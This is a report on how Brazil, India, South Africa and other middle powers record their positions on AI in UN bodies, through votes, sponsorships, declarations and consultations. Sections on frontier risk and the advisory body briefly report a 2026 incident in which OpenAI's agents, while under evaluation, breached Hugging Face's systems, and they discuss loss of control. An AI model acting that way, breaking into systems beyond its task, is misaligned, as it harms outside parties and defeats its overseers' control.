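# Middle powers' stated positions in United Nations AI governance processes

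## Middle powers, the United Nations bodies and how states put positions on record

The United Nations (UN) has treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a separate subject since 2023. The General Assembly has passed resolutions on it, the Secretary-General has appointed an advisory body, the Security Council has held meetings, and in July 2026 governments met in Geneva for the first of a series of annual conferences. The United States and China build almost all of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI. The other 191 UN members also take part in the UN's work on AI, and scholars call those with much more influence than the rest middle powers. Brazil, India and South Africa are among the most active.

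Brazil, India and South Africa did not act alike in September 2026. On the 21st, Norway and Finland launched a call for control of frontier AI. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, is among the 22 names on the launch list in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), but nobody signed for Brazil or India. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, name both countries as signatories of another recent declaration, on multilateralism and UN reform, so a general dislike of joint declarations cannot be the reason. Whether the missing signatures amount to a refusal depends on how much a signature counts as evidence, and on what UN bodies can do with the positions states bring to them.

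### Which states count as middle powers

In AI governance, a middle power is a state with considerable diplomatic influence that is neither a superpower nor a leading developer of frontier AI. The term has no legal standing, and no UN body keeps a list of middle powers. Some scholars rank states by economy, population and armed forces and choose those just below the top tier. Others look at conduct, as in *Relocating Middle Powers* (Cooper, Higgott and Nossal, 1993), which identifies these states by their habit of seeking multilateral solutions and accepting compromise. This second approach is poorly suited to judging whether middle powers could broker an agreement on AI, because it includes only states that already behave like brokers.

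Eduard Jordaan (2003), in *The Concept of a Middle Power in International Relations*, distinguished traditional middle powers from emerging ones. Traditional middle powers, such as Canada and Australia, are rich, stable and fairly equal societies without much influence over their own regions. Emerging ones, such as Brazil and South Africa, have more unequal societies, younger democracies and considerable regional influence. Jordaan expected traditional middle powers to answer demands for a fairer world order with concessions, and emerging ones to press for reform themselves without wanting to overturn the order.

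The distinction only partly fits the AI record. Canada and Australia signed the Norwegian and Finnish call, but so did South Africa, Kenya and Türkiye. The distinction was clearer two months later, when a UN committee voted on a Russian text about AI governance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, objected, while Mexico voted in favour, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

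India is hard to classify as a middle power. It has the world's largest population, nuclear weapons and one of the largest economies, it seeks a permanent seat on the Security Council, and its officials prefer to describe it as a leading power in the making. By those measures, "middle" understates its standing. But its average income is low and it has no frontier AI model. This report includes it as a middle power because it has to bargain over systems that others build. In September 2026 its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models, which suggests that the government does not regard this situation as permanent.

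### Why a country without frontier models has a stake

Frontier AI risk means severe harm from the most capable models. People might misuse a model to prepare a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The people in charge of a system might also lose control of it, meaning they can no longer reliably steer, restrain or halt it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, defined loss of control in roughly this way in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which was about a real incident. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was evaluating AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

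The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that a local failure could spread across national borders. Having no AI laboratory does not protect a country from that. The Panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had gone further in July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that science cannot currently guarantee against catastrophic harm as capabilities grow, whether from the systems themselves or from malicious users.

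Poorer countries are also less able to respond. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said in November that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams, the specialists who contain cyberattacks and similar emergencies, while low-income countries have six. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported from the same briefing that many governments also cannot test a model built by a foreign company. Gill's figures do not cover middle-income countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa. Defenders in any country have little time to act. EconoTimes reported that a Microsoft executive told the Security Council that the median time between the discovery of a security weakness and a working attack is now under 24 hours.

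The second concern is access. If a few governments and companies decide which models are too dangerous to release, they also decide who gets to use the rest. In September, Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took the calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". The two concerns can conflict for a government, since strict control of models addresses the first but may worsen the second. The usual remedy offered is capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions to use and govern AI. Participants at a November summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, asked for both an initiative to keep frontier models under human control and shared regional pools of the processors that AI runs on, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks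 worldwide* (2026).

### What each UN body can decide

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Under the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, the Assembly can discuss and make recommendations on almost anything, but its resolutions on AI do not oblige governments to change what they do at home. Its decisions do take effect inside the UN, where it sets the budget that members must pay, elects members of other bodies and creates new ones. Resolution 79/325 of August 2025 created the Scientific Panel and the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, although no state has to follow the recommendations of either.

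This helps to explain why so much UN bargaining on AI concerns appointments, mandates and money, where an Assembly text has immediate effect. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes one such dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have some role in guiding the Panel and a larger one in nominating its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

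Much of the Assembly's drafting happens in six main committees, where every member state also has a seat. The First Committee deals with disarmament, for example, and the Second with economic development. A committee does not make final decisions. It "recommends" drafts for the Assembly to adopt, in the standard wording of United Nations reports on the Second Committee's work. As of the start of December 2026, the Second Committee had approved the Russian text on AI governance in late November and the full Assembly was due to take it up in December, according to Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

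The Security Council has fifteen members and is the one UN body whose decisions all member states have agreed to carry out. Each of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto substantive decisions. A binding Council measure on frontier AI could therefore pass only if neither the United States nor China, the two countries where companies build such AI, vetoed it. The Council can also meet just to hear speeches, which creates no obligations. Middle powers take part as elected members with two-year terms or as guests invited to speak.

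The Secretary-General cannot bind states. António Guterres, who holds the post, can convene meetings, make proposals, commission reports and warn the Security Council of threats to peace. In 2023 he set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI, whose members served in a personal capacity, so its report does not commit their governments. In Bridgetown, Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Gill had said beforehand that the proposal was neither a treaty nor regulation, and that countries could use it to build their own safety institutions.

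A treaty would bind only the states that ratify it. In September, Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked the General Assembly for a UN convention on AI.

The table lists the main steps to date. It includes two texts that governments launched outside UN negotiations, because UN officials and member states now refer to them in UN meetings.

| Date | Body or convener | What happened |
|---|---|---|
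| 18 July 2023 | Security Council | Holds its first meeting on AI |
| October 2023 | Secretary-General | Launches the High-level Advisory Body on AI |
| 21 March 2024 | General Assembly | Adopts its first resolution on AI, without a vote |
| 1 July 2024 | General Assembly | Adopts a resolution on capacity-building, without a vote |
| September 2024 | Advisory body | Publishes its final report |
| 22 September 2024 | General Assembly | Adopts the Pact for the Future, with the non-binding Global Digital Compact annexed |
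| 24 December 2024 | General Assembly | Adopts a resolution on military AI, by vote |
| 26 August 2025 | General Assembly | Creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue (resolution 79/325) |
| 3 March 2026 | Scientific Panel | Meets for the first time, in New York |
| 1 July 2026 | Scientific Panel | Releases its preliminary report |
| 6–7 July 2026 | Global Dialogue | Holds its first session, in Geneva |
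| 8 September 2026 | Global Dialogue | Co-chairs publish their summary |
| 21 September 2026 | Norway and Finland | Launch the Call for Control (outside UN negotiations) |
| 23 September 2026 | Security Council | Meets on AI during the Assembly's high-level week |
| 9 November 2026 | France | Launches the Paris Call for AI safety and security (outside UN negotiations) |
| 23 November 2026 | Barbados and the Secretary-General | Host the Bridgetown summit on AI safety |
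| Late November 2026 | Second Committee | Approves Russia's draft on AI governance, by vote |
| December 2026 | General Assembly | Due to consider the Russian draft |

### How states put a position on record, and what each record proves

A national speech is the easiest record to produce and find. Every September, leaders address the Assembly's general debate on subjects they choose. In 2026, 128 of 194 delegations raised AI, up from five four years earlier, according to the Assembly president's count in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). This count mainly measures attention. A speech shows what a government wants an audience to hear, and it may leave out a subject because of the time limit. In the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix selected, South African Foreign Minister Ronald Lamola asked for an African stake in the rules and linked AI to the continent's critical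 minerals. Three days earlier, Ramaphosa had signed a text calling for mandatory testing of models before release. Reading only one of the two documents would give the wrong idea of South Africa's priorities.

Group statements need more care. The most important group is the Group of 77, which 77 developing countries founded in 1964. It now has 134 members, more than two-thirds of the UN, and usually speaks as "the Group of 77 and China". Brazil, India and South Africa belong to it. Mexico and South Korea left in the 1990s when they joined the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies. The group's chair rotates each year among the regions. Small missions gain a great deal, since one negotiator can sit through months of drafting for dozens of countries that lack the staff to do it themselves.

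The resulting text is one that no member objected to strongly enough to block. It shows that members could tolerate a demand, but not who wanted it, who gave way or who had no view. Positions within the Group of 77 can differ widely. Burkina Faso and Nicaragua co-sponsored the Russian draft, while Zambia abstained and Paraguay voted against it. The useful part of a member's individual statement is therefore often the points it adds after aligning itself with the group.

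Governments send written submissions to consultations such as those the advisory body held. These submissions are the fullest source on what a government would like to see, often including the design of an institution, and readers can use them to compare states that answered the same questions. They are also opening positions in a negotiation, so a ministry may ask for more than it expects to get, and a government's foreign and technology ministries may not want the same thing. Many states never file a submission, usually because they lack staff, so a collection of submissions over-represents better-staffed governments.

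Submissions by states are easy to confuse with summaries by the people who chaired a meeting. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who co-chaired the first Global Dialogue, closed it with an 18-page summary that identified areas of convergence, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Because the summary is the co-chairs' reading of the discussion and no government voted on it, citing it for the view of Brazil or India would be a mistake.

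A state sponsors a draft resolution by putting its name to it. The lead sponsor normally writes the text and runs the negotiation, while co-sponsors may only add their names, sometimes on the day of adoption. A long list of co-sponsors is therefore evidence of successful lobbying as much as of conviction. The number of co-sponsors can also understate support. Russia's draft had four (Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua), but 79 states voted for it.

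A recorded vote is better evidence, because every government in the room votes on the same text at the same time and the UN publishes each vote. EconoTimes reports the UN's count on the Russian draft as 79 in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions (Коммерсантъ reports 42 abstentions). Ten members are missing from the UN's count. A government may be absent to avoid choosing, but it can also be missing because its delegate happened to be away or because it has lost its vote over unpaid dues.

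A state can vote against a text for reasons other than its subject. Canada said its objections were mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive talks there had begun. Neither is an objection to UN work on AI as such, so this vote is not a reliable guide to which states support or oppose AI governance.

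Those reasons come from explanations of vote, the short statements delegations make just before or after a decision. Mexico voted in favour but asked for respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue, which is an argument for more UN activity on AI. Governments choose these public justifications carefully, but a vote with an explanation is still the strongest single piece of evidence of a state's view of a particular text, because it combines a forced choice with a stated reason.

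Most AI resolutions so far have passed by consensus, meaning without a vote, though any state can call for one. Consensus shows only that no state objected strongly enough to do so. Some states will have supported the text, some will not have cared, and some will have disliked it but not wanted to stand alone. Delegations can also distance themselves from the result afterwards. During the General Assembly's 80th session, Argentina told the Second Committee that it disassociated itself from every paragraph in the resolutions that did not match its foreign policy, and promised a note listing them, according to a United Nations transcript. Voting records would not show this, because a text adopted by consensus has none.

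Signing a political declaration such as the Call for Control is voluntary and usually a leader's personal act. A signature is therefore good evidence of support for the declaration's general aims, but it doesn't show that the signatory would accept a binding version. A missing signature is much harder to interpret. The government may reject the content, distrust the sponsors, prefer a text it helped to write, or still be waiting for a ministry to clear the document. It may also have signed something comparable, such as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which 17 states and 10 AI developers had endorsed by late November.

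Endorsement lists also change. The Norwegian and Finnish text carried names from 20 states and the European Commission on 21 September and remained open for endorsement. By 20 November, Gill put the number of states at 32. The absence of Brazil and India at the launch therefore shows only that they were not on the list that day. Calling it a refusal would require other evidence, such as a speech, submission or explanation of vote in which either government objects to what the Call proposes.

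## General Assembly resolutions on AI: who sponsored them and how states voted

Sponsor lists for General Assembly resolutions grow over time, as the endorsement list for the Call for Control did. The United States led the Assembly's first resolution on AI, 78/265. The draft of 11 March 2024, published as the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), listed 55 sponsors, including the United States. When the Assembly adopted the resolution ten days later, 123 other countries had joined the United States as sponsors, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). China was among the 123 but not on the draft's list, so anyone who took that list as final would have wrongly concluded that China was holding back.

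The Assembly addresses civilian and military AI in separate resolutions. Until November 2026 it had adopted its main texts on civilian AI without a vote, so sponsorship is the main evidence of governments' positions in that period. It has voted on military AI resolutions every year since 2024.

### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

When the General Assembly "requests" a report from the Secretary-General, he has to produce it, but the Assembly can only "encourage" or, more firmly, "call upon" governments to act. Most of resolution 78/265 encourages governments to develop rules for AI, test systems for risks before people use them, let outsiders report flaws and incidents, invest in security, and support watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated material. The resolution ties these measures to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on poverty, health, education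 and similar subjects.

The Assembly was firmer about aid and human rights. It called upon states to help developing countries with connectivity, skills, data and computing power, and to urgently mobilise money and technology transfer. The transfers are to be "on mutually agreed terms", so a company or government that owns a technology can still refuse to share it. The Assembly also called upon states to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. This is the closest the resolution comes to a prohibition, but it covers the use of AI systems, so it affects the companies that build or sell them only indirectly.

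China's resolution, 78/311, followed on 1 July and is almost entirely about capacity-building. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) encourages developed countries, and developing countries able to do so, to offer training, technical assistance, joint research laboratories and capacity-building centres. It also asks the Secretary-General to report at the 80th session on the difficulties developing countries face and to recommend remedies.

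The Chinese text calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, a paragraph with no close equivalent in the aid provisions of the American one. It does not mention export controls or investment restrictions, but remarks by China's ambassador, Fu Cong, suggested a connection. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that Fu thanked the United States for its positive role but strongly criticised a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier, which would restrict American investment in Chinese AI. Washington could probably accept the paragraph because it names no measure or country. Middle powers that buy chips and models from both sides also had reason to like it.

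Of the seven middle powers this section follows most closely, Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and Türkiye were on the first sponsor list for the American text, while India, Indonesia and Mexico were not. Those three may have joined in the following ten days, since China was also a late sponsor. We cannot tell from the draft alone, because the UN prints later additions in the official record of the meeting, and the adopted resolution does not list them. The Chinese resolution as adopted has no sponsor list either. Fu's side counted more than 140 sponsors, but the total does not identify which of the seven were among them.

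Sponsorship in 2024 was a poor test of whether a government preferred Washington or Beijing. If 124 states sponsored the American text and more than 140 sponsored the Chinese one, at least 71 of the UN's 193 members must have sponsored both. Brazil and South Africa were early sponsors of the American text, although they belong to the BRICS group of emerging economies with China and Russia.

The four early sponsors may also have found much of what they wanted in the resolution. Besides paragraphs on aid, it contains the Assembly's endorsement of a larger role for developing countries in international discussions of AI governance. Sponsoring early is somewhat better evidence of interest than sponsoring on the day of adoption, but it doesn't show which paragraphs attracted a government.

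According to its record, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265 without a vote. It adopted 78/311 the same way. After the adoption of 78/265 in March, the American ambassador said that all 193 members had "spoken in one voice", but adoption without a vote does not show that every member supported the text. The sponsor lists for these two resolutions should not be confused with those for resolution 79/325 on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which the Assembly also adopted without a vote.

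### What the civilian resolutions omit

Neither 2024 resolution sets duties for developers of frontier models. In the closest passage of resolution 78/265, which concerns testing, the Assembly encouraged "effective measures" to identify, evaluate and reduce risks during design and before deployment. It did not specify who should test, which models need testing, who should see the results, or what should happen to a model that fails. The Assembly also used the phrase "advanced artificial intelligence systems", without defining it, in a paragraph about sharing information on mutually agreed terms.

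The risks in the text are mostly those that governments were discussing in 2023, such as discrimination, false information, threats to privacy and a wider gap between rich and poor countries. The preamble also mentions accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors", which could include using a model to attack a computer network. It does not describe loss of control. The Chinese resolution refers more briefly to "potential risks and challenges". In discussing open-source AI, meaning models released for anyone to download, run and alter, it mentions benefits and risks together.

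This makes it hard to find a position on frontier AI risk in either text. South Africa, Kenya and Türkiye were early sponsors of 78/265 and two and a half years later signed the Call for Control, which goes much further on testing. Brazil was also an early sponsor, but nobody signed the Call on its behalf at the launch. Support for voluntary testing in 2024 therefore did not reliably predict support for mandatory testing in 2026. The governments were responding to different texts, and frontier models had become far more capable by 2026.

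Both resolutions also exclude military AI, and Resolution 79/325 kept that limit, so the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue may not take up military uses. This exclusion suits governments that want to keep their armed forces out of a discussion about development. It is hard to apply to frontier AI, because the same general-purpose model can write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in an enemy's network. A state worried about models that help attackers would have to raise part of its concern in one UN process and part in another.

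### Votes on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea began the series on military AI in 2024 with UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*. It covers AI in weapons and in systems that support military operations, but not civilian AI. The concerns behind it include an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for war and the spread of the technology to armed groups, according to UN Press' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The Assembly encouraged states to address these concerns at every level but did not prohibit any weapon or use.

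The First Committee approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Seven fewer states took part in the Assembly vote, which accounts for the six fewer yes votes and one fewer abstention. Because the vote was held on Christmas Eve, these absences are weak evidence that any state changed its position.

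All seven middle powers, China and the United States voted for the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), according to its country-by-country voting record. Russia and North Korea voted against it, while Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The 27 members that did not vote included the United Arab Emirates and Zambia, both early sponsors of the American resolution on civilian AI.

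The follow-up, resolution 80/58 of 1 December 2025, set up a three-day meeting in Geneva in 2026 where states could exchange views. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, was to write a factual summary for the First Committee's next session. UN Press' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports that the Assembly adopted the resolution by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Israel and Burundi had moved from yes to no, and Argentina from yes to an abstention. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* also notes the US reversal.

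None of the seven middle powers followed the United States. UN Press names every state that opposed the text or abstained, and the seven are not among them, so each either voted yes or was one of the 16 members that did not vote. Because so few members missed the vote, most or all of the seven probably supported the text.

Middle powers had several reasons for this steadiness, one being that the resolution requires little of them. South Korea told the First Committee that the Geneva exchanges were part of a "step by step process", according to a United Nations transcript. A government can vote for a three-day discussion without committing itself to any rules that might follow. The vote therefore shows wide agreement that the UN should discuss military AI, but not whether India and Mexico, for example, want the same limits on it.

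The best evidence on the limits themselves is what governments wrote when the General Assembly invited their views under resolution 79/239. The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* summarises these submissions. The summary is "without prejudice to their individual positions", so a point in it should be attributed to Brazil or Indonesia only if that government's own submission contains it.

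### Where the middle powers divided

On the day it adopted resolution 80/58, the General Assembly also voted on resolution 80/23, which concerns AI in nuclear command systems. Mexico and other states had proposed the text in the First Committee. NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) describes their concern that a technical fault in an AI system could lead to the accidental use of a nuclear weapon. In the resolution, the Assembly "demanded" human control and oversight of these systems for as long as nuclear weapons exist. This language is much stronger than that of the other AI resolutions, but like them, 80/23 is not binding.

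The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. India had supported the broader resolution on military AI a year before, so its abstention fits its position as a nuclear power better than any general view of AI.

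Resolution 80/23 is relevant to frontier AI because it calls for people to keep control of an AI system whose failure could kill on a very large scale. A majority of UN members, 118 states, voted for it. The vote is weak evidence that the same states would accept limits on commercial models. Most of them have no nuclear weapons, so the resolution requires them to give up nothing, whereas limits on models could affect products they hope to buy or build.

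The seven split differently on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution calling on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on particular kinds of arms, to finish the elements of a possible new agreement. The vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. Türkiye, China, Argentina, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Iran and Nicaragua abstained, while India was not listed among the opponents or abstainers. Türkiye is a large exporter of armed drones, which may explain its caution, but this is an inference and not a stated reason.

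### Drafts in the 81st session

The 81st session opened in September 2026. Its most divisive AI text so far is Russia's draft on the governance of civilian AI, which the Second Committee approved in November by 79 votes to 57. According to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), the draft would sum up the first year of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue and confirm governments' support for both. It would also affirm the UN's central role in coordinating the global discussion of AI and call for technology transfer, linguistic diversity, a narrower digital divide and "digital sovereignty", meaning a state's control over its own data, infrastructure and technology.

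Much of Russia's draft resembles the Chinese resolution that the Assembly adopted without a vote in 2024. In that resolution, the Assembly supported a central role for the UN in international development cooperation, a long-accepted function, whereas Russia's draft gives the UN a central role in the discussion of AI. Russia also introduced its draft when the new bodies were already at work, so some governments saw it as an attempt to steer those bodies.

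Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that other delegations had accused Russia of opening a parallel negotiation, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Global Dialogue and focusing too much on open-source technology. He said the negotiators removed the most contested passages. The United States still complained at the vote that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, according to EconoTimes. Britain said the division showed that the text lacked consensus.

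Chumakov also said that some states opposed the draft because they did not want it to give priority to helping developing countries or to express concern that a few companies and governments hold most of the technology. Both subjects matter to the Group of 77, yet the draft did not unite the group. The 79 votes in favour included those of Russia, Belarus and Mexico, which are not members, so more than 50 of the group's 134 members must have opposed the draft, abstained or not voted.

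Mexico's vote and Zambia's abstention show that a state could agree with Russia's aims while disagreeing with its methods. Cuba argued that developing countries need a meaningful role in creating AI and in setting its rules. Neither EconoTimes nor RAPSI reports how Brazil, India or South Africa voted, and it would be unsafe to guess from their BRICS membership, which predicted little in 2024.

Only yes and no votes count towards the majority for an Assembly resolution of this kind, so the 79 votes in favour were enough, although they came from about two-fifths of UN members. The totals could change when the full Assembly votes simply because attendance differs, as happened in the 2024 vote on military AI.

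The First Committee is also considering AI this session, including the summary of the Geneva exchanges. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, published by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for new law on such weapons, probably refers to the committee's vote in autumn 2026. If so, support is almost unchanged from the 164 votes in the Assembly a year earlier.

### Sponsorship and votes by state

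The table compares the seven middle powers with four other states. "Sponsor" in the first column means that the state was on the list of 11 March 2024. Some of the 2025 entries do not give an exact vote, because UN Press names only the states that opposed a text and, for two of the texts, those that abstained. "Yes or absent" means that the state neither opposed the text nor abstained, and "not against" means that it may have voted yes, abstained or been absent.

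| State | Civilian AI, 78/265 (March 2024) | Military AI, 79/239 (December 2024) | Military AI, 80/58 (December 2025) | Nuclear command, 80/23 (December 2025) | Autonomous weapons (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Sponsor | Yes | Yes or absent | Not against | Yes or absent |
| India | Not on first list | Yes | Yes or absent | Abstained | Yes or absent |
| South Africa | Sponsor | Yes | Yes or absent | Not against | Yes or absent |
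| Indonesia | Not on first list | Yes | Yes or absent | Not against | Yes or absent |
| Mexico | Not on first list | Yes | Yes or absent | Proposed the text | Yes or absent |
| Türkiye | Sponsor | Yes | Yes or absent | Not against | Abstained |
| Kenya | Sponsor | Yes | Yes or absent | Not against | Yes or absent |
| Argentina | Sponsor | Yes | Abstained | Against | Abstained |
| Saudi Arabia | Not on first list | Abstained | Abstained | Not against | Abstained |
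| China | Joined later | Yes | Yes or absent | Abstained | Abstained |
| United States | Led the text | Yes | Against | Against | Against |

The table leaves out resolution 78/311, whose adopted text gives neither votes nor sponsors, and Russia's draft, for which the published accounts omit most of these states' votes.

The seven middle powers kept a consistent position while the United States changed sides. They supported the first military resolution alongside the United States and did not join it in opposing the second. The two resolutions covered the same subject and took mostly the same approach, so the American change was due more to policy in Washington than to anything the middle powers did. Argentina, an early sponsor of the American text, moved in the same direction as the United States in 2025, and it opposed the text on nuclear command although it has no nuclear weapons.

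The seven states differ mainly on resolutions that affect their own weapons. India abstained on nuclear command and Türkiye on autonomous weapons, and each seemingly had less at stake in the resolution on which the other abstained. Income and region explain these differences poorly. Mexico and Türkiye are both OECD members, but Mexico led the campaign for human control of nuclear systems, while Türkiye abstained on autonomous weapons.

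## What states asked for in the advisory body's consultations and the Global Digital Compact

Votes on resolutions show how governments responded to nearly finished texts, but governments also had two opportunities to influence the UN's plans for AI at an earlier stage. From late 2023 the Secretary-General's advisory body collected views on what the UN should do, and from April 2024 member states negotiated the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue both date from this period. There is less evidence of what each government asked for than of how it voted, especially for Brazil, India and South Africa.

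### How the advisory body worked

António Guterres launched the body at the end of October 2023 to run for twelve months. Its 39 members came from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, and served as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They did not all agree with everything in the final report, which they called a "majority consensus" that no member had to endorse in full.

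The body's interim report, published in December 2023, listed functions that international governance should perform rather than designing institutions. These included assessing the state of AI regularly, harmonising safety and risk frameworks, and coordinating the response to emergencies. The most ambitious was "developing binding accountability norms", in the words of a United Nations press release. The final report, published nine months later, made no recommendations that would bind a government or a company.

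Anyone could comment on the interim report through an online form until 31 March 2024, and submissions would be public, according to eTrade for all's *Interim Report*. The body also held three in-person meetings, in New York, Geneva and Singapore, and 18 expert discussions. It published its final report on 19 September 2024, three days before the General Assembly adopted the Compact.

### What governments submitted

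*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, records more than 250 written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. It gives no separate figure for governments. A later slide presentation of the same title traces the submissions to 43 countries, but a country could be included because a university or company there made a submission.

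Online searches turn up no written submission in the name of Brazil, India, South Africa or the African Group, the UN's caucus of African states, though one may exist. Governments could also give their views in the more than 40 engagements in which the body briefed and consulted member states, UN agencies and others, and a ministry that had done so had little reason to fill in a form.

Most of the African contributions that can be found came from outside government. *RIA provides feedback on the UN's interim report on AI governance* (2024), from the research institute Research ICT Africa, supported the advisory body's concern that a handful of states and companies were receiving most of the benefits of AI. AI4D's *Submission to the UN on the UN Interim Report* came from a meeting of mostly African institutions. It is the closest thing to an official African submission because a federal communications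 ministry and a South African human rights body attended the meeting, though a ministry's attendance is much weaker evidence of a government's position than a text the ministry signed.

Comments from intergovernmental organisations also may not represent their members' positions. The OECD (2024), for example, said its comments did not necessarily reflect the views of its member countries.

### Seven recommendations

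The body's main complaint about existing arrangements was that most countries had no part in them. It looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declarations from the AI safety summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries, most of them in the global South, had joined none.

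The advisory body's first recommendation was an independent scientific panel on AI, whose experts would publish an annual report on capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new risks emerged. The second was a twice-yearly policy dialogue where governments would compare rules and could voluntarily report serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed a national agency. The third was an exchange where standards organisations would keep a common register of definitions and look for gaps.

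To build capacity, the body also recommended a network of training centres that would share expertise, data and computing power, and a global fund to pay for access to these resources in countries that could not afford them. None of the hundred largest computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country. The members hoped to "put a floor under the AI divide", for example by helping a country train a modest model for farmers in a local language. They did not promise equal access, and wrote that even rich countries and companies struggled to obtain enough computing power.

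The sixth recommendation was a global framework for the data used to train AI, with common definitions and template contracts. The seventh was a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the other six.

### Why the body did not propose an agency

Guterres had asked the members to consider a new international agency for AI, but they decided against recommending one for the time being. Their consultations had shown that "the case for an agency with reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement powers" had not been made, and that member states had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. This is the report's clearest statement about what governments wanted, but the members did not name any government or say how many they had asked.

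They also doubted the usual comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Under the IAEA's bargain, states share the peaceful benefits of nuclear energy and promise not to turn it into weapons. Inspectors can check the promise because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and because states control much of the material. But companies hold many of the strongest AI capabilities, and the members expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor difficult to conceal. They considered the aviation and shipping agencies poor models too, because civilian aircraft are easy to tell apart from military ones, while civilian and military uses of general-purpose AI are not.

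The members suggested that governments might reconsider creating an agency if someone was about to develop uncontrollable AI systems, if people deployed systems that nobody could trace to an owner, or if signs of superintelligence appeared. The agency could then investigate incidents, verify that states were keeping their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. The members recognised that a government that waits for a clear threat may respond too late, so they proposed that the scientific panel watch for warning signs. The 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face is the kind of event they had in mind. The Scientific Panel reported on it, but governments have not agreed on what finding should trigger stronger measures.

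### The Compact's negotiation under Sweden and Zambia

The UN ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia, Anna-Karin Eneström and Chola Milambo, co-facilitated the Compact. Co-facilitators write the drafts after listening to delegations, so an early draft reflects what they think states might accept rather than any government's position.

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft* (2024) came out on 1 April, followed by its *Global Digital Compact rev. 1* (2024) on 15 May and *Global Digital Compact rev. 2* (2024) on 26 June. The third revision, *GDC Rev 3* (2024), then went under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a delegation objects by a deadline.

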